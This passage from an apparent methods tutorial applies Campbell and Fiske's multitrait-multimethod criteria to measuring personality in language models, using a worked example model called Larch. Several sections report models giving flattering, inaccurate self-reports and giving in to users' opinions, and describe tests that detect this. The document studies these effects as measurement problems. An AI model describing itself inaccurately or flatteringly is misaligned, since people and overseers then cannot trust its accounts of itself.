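Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. The bold values should be clearly above zero. Each should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, and also higher than those between different traits measured by the same method. Finally, the traits should correlate with each other in a similar pattern whichever method measures them.

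The judge and the readers meet the first three criteria for agreeableness. Their agreeableness scores correlate at .45, which is higher than the correlations between different traits, both across the two methods (.18 and .20) and within each one (.40 for the judge and .25 for the readers). The evidence for conscientiousness is weaker, because the judge's two trait scores correlate more closely with each other (.40) than its conscientiousness scores do with the readers' (.30). The questionnaire fails for both traits. Its scores are very reliable, but its two traits correlate at .70 with each other and hardly at all with the other methods. It probably measures how favourably a model describes itself.

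How much the matrix can show depends on the methods it compares. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* used two questionnaires as the methods and required correlations for the same trait to exceed those for different traits by more than .40 on average. This is a demanding test of whether the traits are distinct. But a model that describes itself inaccurately will probably do so in both questionnaires, so their agreement can't show that either one predicts the model's writing.

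Zhang and colleagues used more varied methods: self-ratings, choices in described situations, and open-ended answers scored by a judge. For the 75 well-known figures, scores for the same trait from different methods agreed more closely than scores for different traits in only 68% of the tests.

### The order of the checks

When two methods don't agree, Campbell and Fiske advise considering whether both are inadequate, whether one of them measures something else, and whether the trait is really a single tendency. For a judge and a questionnaire, this leads to five checks:

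| Possible cause | Sign | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The comparison is too small | The interval includes the correlation expected from the measures' errors | Calculate that correlation and the interval | Test more models or use more accurate measures |
| 2. The opening drives the text | Scores rise and fall with the slant of the openings | Reverse the slant and score again | Balance the openings and add more |
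| 3. The questionnaire answer follows the desirable option | Most traits lean towards the flattering end | Offer pairs of equally desirable statements | Use the scores from the pairs |
| 4. The judge does not transfer | Readers and judge agree less about the model's texts than about people's | Have readers rate both without knowing the source | Retrain or replace the judge |
| 5. The two refer to different situations | Both measures pass the other checks and still disagree | Ask about and observe the same situation | Report each situation separately |

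The first check needs only arithmetic, and the next two take little effort. The check on transfer comes later because it requires human readers. The check on situations comes last because a fault in the measure can easily be mistaken for a difference between situations.

#### Is there anything to explain?

Among the 200 people, the judge's scores for agreeableness correlated at .32 with the questionnaire scores. A person who scores 1.0 standard deviation above average on the questionnaire should therefore score about 0.32 above average with the judge. The judge's scores for such people vary around that value with a standard deviation of √(1 − .32²) = 0.95. Larch's judge score of −0.5 is 0.82 below the expected score, and about 19% of people with the same questionnaire score would score that low or lower.

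So the conflict that looked clear in the first table could be ordinary error. The researcher needs better evidence to claim that Larch's self-reports and its writing differ by more than such error would explain, and the remaining checks can provide it.

#### The openings

Situations can influence answers much more than personality does. In *Measure what Matters* (2025), models with assigned personas responded to scenarios. The scenario accounted for 39% of the variation in responses and the persona for about 4%, which is a lower bound.

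Many of Larch's openings are about annoyances, such as "My neighbour woke me up again, and I". A model that only matches the tone of its openings would sound disagreeable after these. The researcher writes a version of each with the opposite slant, such as "My neighbour did me a favour, and I", and has both Larch and a group of people continue them. On the new openings, Larch scores −0.4 relative to people, almost the same as before, so the openings aren't the main cause. If it had scored +0.5, the average of the two versions would have been the better estimate.

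#### The questionnaire answers

Larch's questionnaire profile is flattering, like those of many chat models. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 scored 1.6 standard deviations above the human average on conscientiousness, 1.1 above on openness and 0.8 above on agreeableness. It scored 1.1 below on neuroticism and about average on extraversion. A flattering profile doesn't prove that the answers are wrong, since developers train assistants to be careful and kind.

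A habit of agreeing with everything is easy to detect. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) measures the correlation between respondents' agreement with positively keyed statements and their agreement with negatively keyed ones, before reverse-scoring. The correlation is negative when differences in the trait dominate and positive when differences in answering habits do. If random error is small, the share of variance due to habit is (1 + *r*)/2, so a correlation of .2 means 60%. But a model that always picks the flattering answer will agree that it is kind and deny that it insults people. A model that really had the trait would give the same answers, so this check can't detect the habit.

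Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested for flattering answers directly. Nine models played 50 characters with known Big Five profiles, answering once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the scores shifted a great deal towards the desirable end. The shift was much smaller when the models were given 30 pairs of statements about different traits, matched so that neither statement in a pair was noticeably more flattering. The pairs also largely preserved the characters' intended profiles, though the trade-off between reducing the shift and preserving the profiles varied by model.

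Counting the choices would take a point from one trait whenever it gave a point to another, so Okada and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates each trait's level separately.

When told to make the best impression, Larch raises its agreeableness score only from 4.4 to 4.5. Its first answers may have been honest, or they may already have been as flattering as it could make them. Having Larch and the 200 people answer the matched pairs helps to distinguish these explanations. Larch's agreeableness score then falls from +1.0 to +0.3, so most of its high self-rating depended on a flattering answer being available.

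#### The judge

Two automatic judges can give almost unrelated scores to the same text. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared two tools, SEANCE and LangExtract, and found that their scores for the same trait had an average correlation of .06. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven language models scored the same set of calls, and differences between the calls explained 34% of the variation in scores. The rest came from differences between the models and from how each model treated particular calls.

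More continuations won't solve this. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that the effect of a fixed scoring method remains until the researcher varies the method.

Three readers rate each of 300 texts by people and 300 by Larch without knowing who wrote them. The judge's scores correlate with the readers' at .50 for people and .47 for Larch, so the judge works about equally well on both. The readers place Larch 0.4 standard deviations below people, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to −0.2. This level matters as much as the correlation, because if the readers had placed Larch at +0.3, the judge would have ranked its texts correctly but scored all of them too low.

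#### The situations

A broad statement such as "I sympathise with others' feelings" doesn't specify a situation. Larch may answer it as an assistant talking to users, while its continuations describe a narrator and a noisy neighbour.

More specific questions can help. Kocielnik and colleagues compared Big Five questionnaires with questions about the exact behaviour under test, such as how carefully the model intended to turn over cards in a particular game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions correlated with behaviour at .40 on average across three tasks, while no Big Five trait correlated above .07.

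But a model can also match its behaviour to an answer it has just given. When the researchers moved the task to a separate conversation, the correlation between questionnaire answers and behaviour fell only from .67 to .53 for honesty, but from .47 to −.07 for giving in to a user's opinion. Models that gave in more in one setting did not tend to do so in the other (−.02), so a questionnaire could hardly have predicted this behaviour. Researchers should therefore give the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, and check first that the behaviour repeats.

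The two results can still differ when the situations match. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turned questionnaire statements into 2,262 realistic requests for advice, each with one action that fitted the statement and one that opposed it. The self-reports of 25 models still predicted their recommendations poorly. For example, models often endorsed thinking before acting but then recommended the impulsive option.

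Larch is an easier case. The researcher has it answer 100 messages from users, some of them rude, and has people answer the same messages. Blind readers rate Larch's replies 0.6 standard deviations more agreeable than the people's. In separate conversations, Larch rates the statement "When a user insults me, I stay patient" 4.7 and "When I narrate a quarrel, the narrator gives way" 2.2. Both ratings fit what the readers found.

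#### The verdict on Larch

The judge scored the continuations correctly. The questionnaire score was too high because Larch tended to choose flattering answers, and it was too general to distinguish how Larch treats users from how it writes a narrator. The researcher should report agreeableness as −0.4 for first-person stories and +0.6 for replies to users, and should not use the original +1.0 as an estimate of either.

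It is still unclear whether the judge and the questionnaire rank the 25 models alike. The correlation for agreeableness rises from .05 to .21 (interval −.20 to .56) when the matched pairs replace the ordinary questionnaire.
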